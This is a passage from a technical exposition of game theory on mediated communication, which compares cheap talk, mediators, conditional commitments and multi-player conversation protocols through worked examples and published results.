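| Type 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Type 2 | 2, 5 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |

Whatever her type, the sender ranks the actions j3, j1, j4, j2 from best to worst. If the receiver assigns probability μ to type 1, he expects a payoff of 5(1 − μ) from j1, 4 − μ from j2, 3 + μ from j3 and 5μ from j4. He therefore plays j1 when μ is below 1/4, j2 between 1/4 and 1/2, j3 between 1/2 and 3/4, and j4 above 3/4.

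Without communication μ is 2/5, so he plays j2. The sender gets 0 and the receiver 3.6.

**Cheap talk.** Suppose the sender can send one of two messages directly to the receiver. Type 1 always sends m1, while type 2 sends m1 with probability 2/3 and m2 otherwise. After m2, the receiver knows the type is 2 and plays j1. After m1, which he hears with probability 0.8, both types are equally likely and he is indifferent between j2 and j3. If he plays j3 with probability 2/3, both messages give the sender 2, so she is willing to randomize between them.

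The receiver gets 0.8 · 3.5 + 0.2 · 5 = 3.8. (Forges gives 59/15, or about 3.93, but the strategies yield 57/15.) The sender can't get more than 2 from a single message. All the messages she uses must give her the same payoff, and a payoff above 2 requires a belief of at least 1/2 after each of them, which is impossible because the beliefs have to average 2/5.

**A mediator who takes reports.** After a report of type 1, the mediator recommends j3 with probability 3/4 and j4 with probability 1/4. After a report of type 2, it recommends j1 or j3 with probability 1/2 each. Either report gives the sender 2.5, so she has no reason to lie. The receiver has three recommendations to consider:

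| Recommendation | Probability | Chance of type 1 | Payoff from obeying | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1 | 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 4 from j2 |
| j3 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 3.5 from j2 |
| j4 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 4 from j3 |

He always obeys, and gets 0.4 · 5 + 0.6 · 3.5 = 4.1.

**A mediator who knows the type** can recommend j3 to the receiver whenever the type is 1. When the type is 2, the mediator recommends j3 with probability 2/3 and j1 otherwise. The receiver's beliefs are the same as with cheap talk, but he now always plays j3 when he considers the two types equally likely, which the sender prefers. The sender gets 0.8 · 3 + 0.2 · 2 = 2.8, and the receiver gets 3.8.

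| Arrangement | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 3.6 |
| Cheap talk | 2 | 3.8 |
| Mediator who takes reports | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Mediator who knows the type | 2.8 | 3.8 |

Each arrangement in the table is the best one of its kind for the sender. The receiver does better when the mediator knows less because the mediator must then give type 2 a reason to be honest. If the omniscient mediator's rule relied on reports, type 2 would get 2.67 from honesty and 3 from claiming to be type 1. To remove this temptation, the mediator sometimes recommends j4 after a report of type 1, which makes that report less attractive. The receiver plays j4 only if he is nearly sure that the type is 1, so the mediator has to reveal the type more often, with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2. The receiver gets 5 when the type is revealed and 3.5 otherwise, which accounts for his gain of 0.3.

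The receiver benefits here because the sender's interests determine the device. An omniscient mediator who served the receiver would always reveal the type, giving the receiver 5 and the sender 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 2 = 1.6.

### Reports that the mediator can partly check

In some games, a mediator can rule out some lies but not all. For example, only a licensed doctor can show a licence. *Communication Equilibria with Partially Verifiable Types* (Forges and Koessler, 2005) studies such games. One simple way to model them is to give each type t_i a set R(t_i) of types it can claim to be, always including t_i itself. The inequality for lying and disobeying then has to hold only for reports t_i′ in R(t_i). If every type can claim to be any other, the result is communication equilibrium. When types can only tell the truth, as with strong mediators in large games, only the obedience constraints remain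 and the result is a Bayesian solution.

The sender's best payoff depends on which lies the mediator can detect. In Salamanca's game the omniscient mediator's rule fails only because type 2 wants to pass as type 1. If type 1 holds a certificate that type 2 can't obtain, the mediator can ask for it and give the sender 2.8. If only type 2 holds a certificate, it stops type 1 from passing as type 2, which she doesn't want to do anyway. Type 2 can still claim to be type 1, so the sender's best payoff stays at 2.5.

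Partial verification also weakens the revelation principle, as Green and Laffont showed in 1986. Suppose that type A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, but A cannot pass as C. A mediator who wants to reward B and C but not A can reward anyone who claims to be C. B then claims to be C and gets the reward, but A cannot. No rule that induces truthful reports achieves this outcome, because if B were rewarded for reporting truthfully, A would claim to be B.

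Players who cannot lie may still stay silent, and the timing of disclosure can matter. Forges describes later work with Koessler on players who can prove their types but don't have to. In one example, every type of the informed player does better by waiting to present the proof than in any equilibrium with a single round of disclosure.

### When a mediator beats plain talk

Salamanca's game has transparent motives, meaning that the sender's payoff depends on the receiver's action but not on the state. Corrao and Dai (2023), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, characterise what a mediator can add in all such games.

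They describe a device by the beliefs it produces. With two states, let μ be the probability that the receiver gives to state 1 after hearing the mediator, let v be the sender's resulting payoff, and let p be the prior. The average of μ must equal p, and v must come from a best response to μ. The sender's honesty adds one more condition:

Cov(μ, v) = E[(μ − p)v] = 0.

This follows from Bayes' rule. A sender who reports state 1 expects a payoff of E[μv]/p, and one who reports state 0 expects E[(1 − μ)v]/(1 − p). These are equal exactly when the covariance of μ and v is zero. If the sender did better on average when the receiver's belief in state 1 was high, she would always report state 1.

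The three kinds of communication differ only in this condition. A mediator who can verify the state faces none, one who relies on reports needs zero covariance, and cheap talk requires v to be the same after every message.

The condition gives a quick proof that 2.5 is the most the sender can get from a mediator in Salamanca's game. Consider the adjusted payoff

v − 3.75(μ − 0.4)v + 6.25(μ − 0.4).

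It has the same average as v, because the two added terms average zero under any honest device. It is at most 2.5 for each of the receiver's possible beliefs and best responses, and it reaches 2.5 only at beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1 with the actions j1, j3 and j4, which are the ones the mediator uses. Salamanca Lugo uses virtual utilities to solve sender-receiver games in general, and this is a small case of that method. Corrao and Dai show that a mediator never needs more than 2n − 1 messages when there are n states, so three messages are enough here.

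**When verifying the state helps.** Corrao and Dai prove that, with transparent motives, a mediator who relies on reports can do as well for the sender as one who can verify the state only when cheap talk can too. They take any honest device and make each message more likely if its payoff to the sender is above average and less likely if it is below. Beliefs and payoffs are uncorrelated under an honest device, so this change leaves the average belief the same, and a mediator who knows the state could use the new probabilities. The sender's average payoff rises unless every message gave her the same payoff, in which case cheap talk would have been enough.

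In Salamanca's game, multiplying the probability of each message by 1 + ε(v − 2.5) raises the sender's payoff to 2.5 + 0.45ε, where 0.45 is the variance of v. ε can be at most 2/3, where the probability of j4 reaches zero. At that value, the device is the omniscient mediator's, with j1 at 0.2, j3 at 0.8 and a payoff of 2.8.

The theorem requires transparent motives. In the pigeon game at equal odds, the mediator gives the sender 3/2, as much as a mediator who knows the state could give her, while cheap talk gives her only 1. Her preferences depend on the state, so the same device can appeal to her in A and B for different reasons.

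**What makes a mediator useful.** A mediator beats cheap talk if some direction away from the prior leads first to a belief that gives the sender more than cheap talk does, and then to one that gives her less. With finitely many actions, this condition is necessary and sufficient for almost every prior. In Salamanca's game, cheap talk gives the sender 2. The belief 1/2, which is 0.1 above the prior, gives her 3, and the belief 1, which is 0.6 above the prior, gives her 1. Because the second belief is six times as far from the prior, one unfavourable message can offset six favourable ones in the covariance condition. The mediator uses j3 with probability 0.6 and j4 with probability 0.1, and the sender's net gain is 0.5.

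Corrao and Dai illustrate the condition with an online platform. A seller knows whether a laptop suits designers or gamers, and the buyers are two designers and one gamer. Each buyer values a suitable laptop at 1 and an unsuitable one at 0, and the price is 1/3. If buyers think the laptop suits gamers with probability μ, all three buy when μ is between 1/3 and 2/3. Only the designers buy below that range, and only the gamer buys above it.

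If the prior is 1/6, the seller sells two laptops under cheap talk. A platform that can verify the seller's claims could raise average sales to 2.5 by sometimes leaving buyers just unsure enough for the gamer to buy as well. A platform that relies on the seller's report can reach 2.25. If the report is "gamers", the platform reveals it with probability 3/8 and otherwise sends an ambiguous message. If the report is "designers", the platform sends the ambiguous message with probability 1/4 and otherwise reveals the report. Average sales are 2.25 after either report, and buyers' total surplus rises from 1 without communication to about 1.08. For priors below 1/6, buyers do better with the platform than in any cheap-talk equilibrium.

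If the prior is above 2/3, only the gamer buys. A platform that could verify claims would still increase sales, but one that relied on reports would not. If buyers become more certain that the laptop suits gamers, they still buy one in total, and if they become less certain, they buy two or three. Sales are never lower than under cheap talk, whatever buyers believe, so a platform that relied on reports could not offset messages that raise sales with messages that lower them.

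Corrao and Dai find a similar pattern in lobbying. A lobbyist wants a policymaker to drop the status quo, but the policymaker will do so only if she is sufficiently certain which new policy fits the state. When the wrong policy does more harm, an intermediary helps the lobbyist over a wider range of priors.

The sender's bias limits mediation differently in the model used in *Noisy talk*, where the sender wants an action higher than the receiver's ideal by a fixed amount b. A single direct message carries no information if b is above 1/4. Forges reports a 2009 result by Goltsman, Hörner, Pavlov and Squintani that a mediator can still convey useful information up to b = 1/2, but not beyond. A mediator who knew the state would reveal it whatever the bias, and both players would want this before the sender learned the state. Their expected payoffs differ only by the constant b², so they gain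 equally when the receiver chooses more accurately.

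## Agreements that can be enforced

If players can bind themselves to do what they agreed, nobody can disobey, and the only remaining problem is the temptation to lie about their types. When the mediator already knows the types, by contrast, lying is not a concern, but the players must still want to follow the advice.

In the carrier-pigeon game with equally likely states, the plan with the highest total payoff is X in state A and Y in state B. It fails with a mediator only because the receiver disobeys when told to play Y. If he could sign a binding promise to play Y when told to, the plan would work, giving the sender 2 and the receiver 5/2.

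### Promises that depend on other promises

Often a promise is worth making only if the other side makes one too. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a divorcing couple who face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each spouse gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that spouse gets 4 and the other gets 0. Neither has any private information to lie about. But each spouse always gets 1 more by being aggressive than by cooperating, so both would ignore any advice to cooperate, and a mediator can achieve only payoffs of 1 each.

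Now suppose each spouse can hire a lawyer to act for them. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse who comes alone. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3. If one of them instead hires a tough lawyer or comes alone, the other's flexible lawyer is aggressive, and the spouse who switched gets at most 1. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to hire flexible lawyers.

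The flexible lawyer responds to the kind of lawyer on the other side, not to what that lawyer does. Rules that respond to each other's actions can be circular. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues therefore define a commitment device as a rule that picks an action for each device the opponent might choose, so any pair of devices produces a definite outcome.

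Some agreements also need a lottery. In another of their games, each player fights or gives way. If both fight, each gets 2. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, both get 0. Fighting is better whatever the other player does, so a mediator can achieve only 2 each. The players could get 5 each by binding themselves to a fair coin toss over who gives way. If they randomised separately, their best equal payoff would be 3.125 each, with each player fighting with probability 5/8.

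Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any finite two-player game without private information, a single set of commitment devices has equilibria that yield every feasible pair of payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as the other can hold them to. Repeating the game many times yields the same payoffs, but here the players act only once.

### The theorem for games with private information

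Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, extends this result to Bayesian games in which players make conditional commitments after learning their types. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet three conditions:

- **Feasible.** Some rule q(a | t) produces the payoffs, so that x_i(t_i) = Σ_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} | t_i) Σ_a q(a | t) u_i(t, a) for every type of every player.
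- **Incentive compatible.** No type gains by having the rule applied to another type's report: x_i(t_i) ≥ Σ_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} | t_i) Σ_a q(a | t_i′, t_{-i}) u_i(t, a) for every t_i′.
- **Interim individually rational.** The other players have a single plan against which no type of player i could get more than x_i(t_i).

Forges's 1986 theorem is easy to confuse with the 2013 theorem because both characterise interim payoffs in games where players act once. In the 1986 theorem, players receive recommendations and remain free to ignore them, so its inequality covers every combination of a false report and a replacement rule δ_i. In the 2013 theorem, a player who has signed cannot replace an action, so δ_i disappears. A player can still refuse to sign, and the third condition covers that case.

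Every communication equilibrium meets all three conditions, because no player gains by lying and, by the lemma of Vida and Forges, the equilibrium is interim individually rational. The commitment set therefore contains the mediator's set. The commitment set is also a convex polyhedron, because the conditions are linear in the rule and in the plans for punishing those who refuse. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the mediator's set is the point (1, 1), while the commitment set is a quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (11/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 11/3).

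In the pigeon game, commitments raise the receiver's maximum payoff from 5/2 to 11/4. The rule that achieves this is to play X after a report of A, and Y or Z with probability 1/2 each after a report of B. The sender in state B then gets 1 whether she is honest or not. The receiver cannot get more than 11/4 because the sender's honesty requires x′ + 2y′ − x − 2y to be at least 0. Adding half of this quantity to twice the receiver's payoff, 3x + 2y + 2y′ + 3z′, gives at most 5/2 + 3 = 11/2, so the payoff itself is at most 11/4.

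| Arrangement | Must players want to be honest? | Must they want to obey? | Sender's best | Receiver's best | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator who takes reports | yes | yes | 3/2 | 5/2 | 3.83 |
| Mediator who knows the state | no | yes | 3/2 | 3 | 4 |
| Conditional commitments | yes | no | 2 | 11/4 | 4.5 |

Neither of the last two sets contains the other, because only a mediator who knows the state can give the receiver a payoff of 3, and only commitments can give the sender a payoff of 2.

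### Why the three conditions are enough

Forges shows that one commitment game, with devices that do not randomise, covers the whole set. With two players, one can build such a game by adding reports to the devices that Kalai and colleagues use. Each player, without seeing the other's choice, submits four things:

1. the name of an agreement, meaning a rule q;
2. a type;
3. a number between 0 and 1;
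4. a fallback action.

If both players name the same rule q, their two numbers are added and the whole part is dropped. The result picks a pair of actions with the probabilities that q gives for the submitted types, and both players must take those actions. If they name different rules, or if either player names none, each plays their fallback action.

Any rule q whose payoffs meet the three conditions can be supported by an equilibrium. Both players name q, submit their true types, draw their numbers uniformly from the interval, and draw their fallback actions from the plan that punishes the other player. A player who changes only the number gains nothing, because the other's draw already makes every result equally likely. Incentive compatibility rules out a gain from submitting a false type. A player who names another rule, or none, faces the other's punishment plan and, by individual rationality,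 gets no more than under q. With more than two players, the rules must also identify who refused, and the others must coordinate their punishment.

Conversely, any equilibrium of any commitment game is feasible, because it produces a distribution of actions for each list of types. It is also incentive compatible, because type t_i could choose the device that type t_i′ chooses, and that device would then act the same way for t_i.

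Individual rationality holds because commitment is voluntary. Kalai and colleagues require that a player can always take any action without committing, and that the others' devices cannot detect which action. So the others respond to a player who stays out with one fixed plan, whatever that player's type or action, as individual rationality requires. Without this privacy, the result would fail. In matching pennies, a player can secure an average of 0 by tossing the coin, but an opponent whose device could see the chosen side would win every time.

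The choice of a device can also carry information. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability, and two people must meet there to dig it up. Each lives in one of the places and knows only whether the treasure is at home. They cannot talk, so they find it at most two times in three. With commitments, they always find it. A player with the treasure at home chooses a device that stays there. A player without it chooses one that goes to the other's home if the other's device stays there, and to the third place otherwise.

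In the pigeon game, however, this openness would be a problem. If the receiver could choose a device that responded freely to the sender's report, he would choose one that played Z against "B", and the sender has no action that would punish him. The universal game prevents this by using a report only when both players have named the same rule. A binding contract therefore has to control how the players use the reports as well as what they do.

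### Repetition and proof as substitutes

Players who meet repeatedly can do without contracts when nobody has private information. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, show that repetition cannot always replace contracts when players do have private information. They study players who know their own payoffs, have independent types and care only about long-run averages. If each player has a punishment that works equally well against every type of the other players, every equilibrium payoff of the repeated game lies in the commitment set, but a payoff in the commitment set need not be an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game.

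In one example, two players each choose c or d, and each player is either normal or greedy. Two normal players want to match. Player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1 from (c, c), the payoffs are reversed for (d, d), and a mismatch gives both 0. A greedy player 1 gets 3 from c and 1 from d whatever player 2 does, while a greedy player 2 gets 3 from d and 1 from c whatever player 1 does. Under the plan, two normal players toss a coin to choose between (c, c) and (d, d), a normal player facing a greedy one chooses the greedy player's preferred action, and two greedy players choose (c, d).

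Let ρ be the probability that the other player is normal. An honest normal player 1 expects 2ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1 + ρ. If he claims to be greedy, he gets 3 from a normal opponent and 0 from a greedy one, so he expects 3ρ. Under a binding agreement, a liar cannot abandon the plan, so player 1 is honest as long as ρ is at most 1/2. In the repeated game, a liar who discovers that the other player is greedy can abandon the plan and secure 3/4 a day. Lying then gives him 3ρ + 3(1 − ρ)/4, and he is honest only if ρ is at most 1/5. Forges and Salomon also find public-good games where the repeated game has no equilibrium, whereas the commitment set is never empty because it contains the Nash payoffs of the one-shot game.

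The timing of the players' consent also matters. According to *Feasibility and individual rationality in two-person Bayesian games*, there may be no solution if an informed player signals directly and both players must approve the plan after the signal.

If players could also prove their types, even the honesty condition would no longer apply. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, add devices that disclose a player's true type only to those whose own devices fit the agreement. The equilibrium payoffs are then all the feasible, interim individually rational ones. Their example shows why disclosure is conditional. A country could prevent a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also learn where it is vulnerable, so it admits them only if the other side commits not to attack that spot. In the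 pigeon game, such devices would let the receiver get his full-disclosure payoff of 3.

### A dispute in which obedience costs nothing

In some games, a mediator gains nothing from being able to enforce an agreement, even when the players' interests conflict. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, study two players who must divide something worth 1 or fight over it. The model is meant for international disputes, where no one can force sovereign states to accept a settlement.

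Each player is independently strong with probability π and weak otherwise, and only that player knows their type. War destroys part of the total value of 1. If two players of the same type fight, each gets e < 1/2. If a strong player fights a weak one, the strong player gets f > 1/2. In the following example, war destroys a fifth of the value, and a strong player who fights a weak one gets seven-eighths of what remains. So e is 0.4, f is 0.7, and the weak player gets 0.1.

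The results depend on two ratios, the odds of strength λ = π/(1 − π) and γ = (f − 1/2)/(1/2 − e). The second is a strong player's gain from fighting a weak opponent instead of splitting equally, divided by his loss from fighting a strong one. In the example, γ = 0.2/0.1 = 2. If λ is at least γ, opponents are strong so often that everyone accepts an equal split. The interesting case is λ below γ, where a strong player who knew only the odds would refuse it.

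A mediator hears each player's report in private, then either proposes a division or ends the mediation, in which case the players go to war. Either player can reject the proposal and fight. The table shows the mediator's rule that minimises the chance of war in the example.

| π | Both strong | One strong, one weak | Both weak | Chance of peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | war | 0.7 to 0.3 with probability 1/2, otherwise war | equal split | 0.67 |
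| 1/2 | war | 0.7 to 0.3 | equal split | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | equal split with probability 4/9, otherwise war | 0.7 to 0.3 with probability 2/3, otherwise equal split | equal split | 0.8 |
| 2/3 or more | equal split | equal split | equal split | 1 |

The mediator has to allow some wars because a weak player would otherwise claim to be strong. The most efficient deterrent is to walk away when both players claim strength, since a weak player who bluffs against a strong one then gets only 0.1. When strength is rare, a bluffer seldom meets a strong opponent, so this threat alone doesn't deter bluffing, and the mediator must also let some unequal pairs fight. In general, if λ is at most γ/2, unequal pairs settle with probability 1/(1 + γ − 2λ) and strong pairs always fight. If λ is above γ/2, unequal pairs always settle, and strong pairs settle with probability (2λ − γ)/(λ(γ + 1 − λ)). In the example,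 peace is least likely at π = 0.4, where its probability is 0.648.

An arbitrator collects the same private reports as a mediator but can impose a division. Players decide whether to take part once they know their types, and refusal means war, so the arbitrator's constraints are honesty and individual rationality, as in the 2013 theorem. A mediator faces these constraints too, but must also ensure that players accept each proposal after hearing it and that no player gains by lying and then fighting.

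Hörner and colleagues nevertheless prove that the mediator achieves the same chance of peace, and the same expected payoff for each type, as the arbitrator. When λ is at most γ/2, the arbitrator gives a strong player f against a weak one, which he would accept anyway. In the middle range, the arbitrator may give him less than he would get by fighting. At π = 0.6, the strong player receives about 0.633 against a weak one, but if he were free to refuse, he would fight for 0.7.

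The mediator instead proposes 0.7 two-thirds of the time and 0.5 otherwise, which also averages 0.633. A strong player accepts 0.7 because war could not give him more. When he is offered 0.5, he can't tell whether his opponent is weak or strong, because the mediator also proposes 0.5 to two strong players. His opponent is weak with probability 1/3, so war would give him 0.7/3 + 2 · 0.4/3 = 0.5 on average, and he accepts.

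This works for every value in the middle range. Let h be the probability that the arbitrator settles a strong pair, and let m be the probability that the mediator proposes an equal split to an unequal pair. The arbitrator leaves a strong player just willing to take part, so what he gives up against weak opponents equals what peace saves him against strong ones. The mediator chooses m so that the strong player's average share against a weak one matches the arbitrator's. That makes his average sacrifice m(f − 1/2), and the arbitrator's condition becomes

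(1 − π) m (f − 1/2) = π h (1/2 − e).

The left side is a strong player's expected gain from rejecting an equal split when the opponent is weak, and the right side is his expected loss from rejecting it when the opponent is strong. Because the same equation sets these equal, he is willing to accept the mediator's proposal.

If γ is below 1, war is very costly and the mediator must also hide some information from players who report weakness. Otherwise, a strong player could claim to be weak, learn from an equal split that the opponent really is weak, and attack. The mediator prevents this by sometimes proposing f and 1 − f to two weak players, so that a player who reported weakness cannot always tell from the proposal whether the opponent is weak.

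Hiding information wastes none of the players' payoff here, because they care only about their average share and every peaceful division adds up to 1. A lottery over 0.7 and 0.5 can therefore replace a share of 0.633 without waste. In the pigeon game, by contrast, the cover needed to keep the receiver obedient wastes some of the players' payoff.

Hörner and colleagues assume that the mediator is impartial, wants only to minimise the chance of war, and can commit to walking away. The last assumption matters most, because a mediator who has just heard both players claim to be strong will want to propose an equal split instead of walking away. If weak players expect that, they will claim to be strong. The problem is worse for an arbitrator. Hörner and colleagues find that players would not agree to any arbitration if the arbitrator couldn't commit to walking away.

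## Replacing the mediator with conversation

Players may prefer to do without a mediator if they don't trust an outsider to keep secrets or follow a rule. The simplest substitute is cheap talk, in which players send each other messages directly before they act. These messages are unverifiable and don't directly affect payoffs. By the revelation principle, every equilibrium outcome of such a conversation is a communication equilibrium, so cheap talk can never achieve more than a mediator can. Whether it can achieve as much depends mostly on the number of players.

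### Two people who hear every word

Suppose that two players without private information talk for as long as they like. When they stop, both know everything that was said, so they must play a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Before the conversation starts, they therefore face a lottery over Nash equilibria. Vida and Forges note that this is why two players cannot copy a mediator's private recommendations. In Aumann's two-by-two game, talk can do no better than public recommendations, which give a total payoff of at most 6, compared with 6.67 for private ones.

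Talk can sometimes convey part of a player's private information, but not in the carrier-pigeon game. In state A, the sender would always choose the message most likely to make the receiver play X. Any other message would then reveal state B and lead to Z, so she would avoid it in state B too, and the receiver would learn nothing. Longer conversations don't help either, as Aumann and Hart's 2003 description of all the equilibria of long conversations with one informed player can be used to check. Talk therefore leaves both players with the payoffs they would get without communication.

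The pigeon game has three actions, the fewest for which such an example exists. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) shows that in sender-receiver games where the receiver has only two actions, a mediator cannot raise either player's best payoff above what a long conversation can achieve. With three actions, a mediator can help both. Even with two actions, a mediator may be very useful to a third person whose payoff depends on the state and the receiver's choice.

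### Four or more players

With more players, some can talk out of the others' hearing. *Universal Mechanisms* (Forges 1990) constructs a single scheme of conversation that works for every Bayesian game with at least four players. Any payoff that a mediator can achieve in such a game is an equilibrium payoff of the game preceded by this conversation. The scheme is the same whatever payoffs the players are aiming for, and it needs only finitely many messages in equilibrium. It builds on a method for games without private information that the mathematician Imre Bárány published in 1992. The exact results assume that the relevant probabilities and payoffs are rational numbers.

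The players have to draw a list of actions at random in such a way that each learns only their own action. Gerardi explains the basic trick with three players and three equally likely lists, where only player 3 needs to learn what to do:

1. Player 1 secretly shuffles the three lists and gives each one a secret code name, say red, green or blue.
2. Player 1 tells player 2 the code names in their shuffled order.
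3. Player 2 picks a position in this order at random and tells player 3 the code name found there.
4. Player 1 gives player 3 a dictionary that translates each code name into player 3's own action and nothing else.

Player 3 looks up the code name and learns her action. If two lists give her the same action, she cannot tell which of them the others drew. Player 1 knows what the names mean but not which one player 2 picked, and player 2 knows the name but not its meaning. Neither can bias the draw, because the other's random choice alone makes all three lists equally likely.

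Player 2 could pass on the wrong code name, so Bárány has two players send each message, and a lie then shows up as a discrepancy. The receiver stops the conversation, the players check the record, and they punish the liar by holding that player to the lowest payoff they can. Gerardi points out that the punishers may not want to carry out the punishment, and that the receiver may prefer to keep quiet about the discrepancy.

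In Gerardi's scheme, three players send each message and the receiver believes the majority. A single liar can't change what the receiver believes, so the scheme needs no punishments. It requires at least five players, and if they have private information, every combination of types must be possible. Gerardi proves that the players can then achieve every communication equilibrium by talking, even under sequential equilibrium, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out.

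Later work reduced the number of players to four. In *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Āzacis, 2024), the players hold eleven conversations at once, one main and ten in reserve.

- In the main conversation, a single player sends each message. At the end, everyone who should know the message announces a scrambled version of it at the same moment. If the versions differ, someone has cheated.
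- In six of the reserve conversations, one particular pair of players never talks directly. Anything that one has to tell the other travels in two pieces through the remaining two players. To send the digit 7, for example, a player could send a random digit, say 4, through one helper and the difference, 3, through the other. Neither helper learns anything about the message.
- In each of the last four, one player receives messages but never sends any.

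If the main conversation fails its check, the players use the first of the six that passes. If none passes, they compare the messages they have sent and received, work out who cheated, and use the conversation in which that player was silent. Since all eleven conversations lead to the same lottery over actions, cheating cannot change the odds. The players do not need to punish anyone, so it does not matter whether they would be willing to.

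*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* reaches the same number with a different argument. In the paper, a player who receives an inconsistent message believes that whoever cheated did so only in messages to that player, and that the others have been honest with one another. That player therefore expects everyone else to carry on as planned, and sees no better option than to do the same.

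This proof also covers coalitions. If up to k players may deviate together, n players can replace the mediator whenever n is greater than 3k, but in some games they cannot when n is 3k or less. If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, n must be greater than 4k, because a player who stays silent on purpose looks the same as one whose message is late. With k = 1, these bounds are four players when messages arrive on time and five when they may not.

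### Three players

When three players talk, one of them can hear conflicting reports from the other two and have no majority to follow. Bárány gave an example in which three players cannot replace a mediator by talking. To replace one, they need a punishment plan that works even if they don't know who deviated. If any two players follow the plan, the third must get strictly less than in the mediated equilibrium, whatever he does.

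Elchanan Ben-Porath claimed in a 2003 theorem that three players are enough when a similar punishment exists. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, find that the theorem is correct but its proof is not. Ben-Porath's conversation ends after a fixed number of rounds, and they prove that no fixed number works for all three-player games. If everyone knows when the conversation will end, the punishment stops working at some point because a player who has already learned enough has little left to fear from it. A conversation of random length avoids this problem, and its expected number of rounds need not grow with the payoffs at stake. Ben-Porath's 2021 correction repairs the original proof for four or more players.

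Abraham and colleagues also show that no universal scheme like the one Forges found for four players exists for three. With three players, the conversation has to depend on the payoffs of the particular game.

### Two players talking in stages

Two players who can talk only to each other can still do better with several rounds of messages than with one, and the model from *Noisy talk* shows how much better. In this model, the receiver wants the action to equal the sender's number θ, the sender wants it to equal θ + b, and each loses the squared distance between the action taken and the one they want.

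Let b be 0.1. In the best equilibrium with a single message, the sender says whether θ is below or above 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. The receiver's expected loss is 0.0308, compared with 0.0833 if he learns nothing. The following conversation, of a kind that Krishna and Morgan proposed in 2004, does slightly better:

1. The sender says whether θ is below or above 0.2. If it is below, the receiver chooses 0.1 and the conversation ends.
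2. If it is above, both players name a whole number from 1 to 9 at the same moment. The remainder after dividing the sum by 9 gives them a fair lottery over 0 to 8 that neither can bias.
3. If the remainder is 0, 1, 2 or 3, the talk ends and the receiver chooses 0.6.
4. Otherwise, the sender says whether θ is below or above 0.4, and the receiver chooses 0.3 or 0.7.

The lottery gives the sender a reason to report truthfully in the first step. When θ is 0.2, her preferred action is 0.3. Saying "below" leads to 0.1, a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" leads to 0.3 with probability 5/9, for no loss, and to 0.6 with probability 4/9, for a loss of 0.09, so her expected loss is also 0.04. She prefers to say "below" when θ is lower and "above" when it is higher. The receiver's expected loss is 0.03.

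No mediator could do better, because of two facts used in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009). Let L be the receiver's expected loss and y the action he takes.

- An obedient receiver chooses the average state given what he has heard. The average of θy therefore equals the average of y², and L is 1/3 minus that average. The sender's expected loss is L + b².
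- If the sender has no reason to lie, her loss at θ changes with θ at the rate −2(ȳ(θ) − θ − b), where ȳ(θ) is the average action after she reports θ.

Let ℓ be the sender's loss when θ = 0. Adding up the changes from there and averaging over θ gives L + b² = ℓ − 2L + b, so

L = (b(1 − b) + ℓ) / 3.

Since ℓ cannot be negative, L is at least b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.03 when b is 0.1. A device reaches this limit exactly when the sender gets her favourite action, b, for certain in the lowest state, as she does in the conversation above.

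For b between 1/8 and 1/2, a mediator can reach the limit with two recommendations. If the reported θ is below (1 − 2b)/3, the mediator recommends b. Otherwise it recommends (2 − b)/3 with probability 9/(8(1 + b)) and b the rest of the time. At b = 1/8 this probability is 1, so the mediator adds no noise and the players could do as well with a single message. Above 1/8, the mediator has to randomise. Goltsman and colleagues explain that a mediator who adds no noise is useless in this model because the sender could pass on or hold back the same information herself.

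| b | Receiver's loss, one message | Receiver's loss, mediator | Talk in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | matches the mediator |
| 1/8 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | matches the mediator |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | beats one message, falls short of the mediator |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | beats one message, falls short of the mediator |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | no gain from Krishna and Morgan's conversations |
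| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | no communication is useful |

Krishna and Morgan's conversations help if b is below 1/√8, or about 0.354. The limit is 1/4 for a single message and 1/2 for a mediator. Goltsman and colleagues prove that a conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the mediator if b is at most 1/8 but not if b is between 1/8 and 1/2. They could not determine how well such conversations do in the second range. Work by Chen, Goltsman, Hörner and Pavlov in 2017 suggests that the best length may not exist, because within one class of conversations, adding a round always improves on the best result with fewer rounds when b is between 1/8 and 1/√8.

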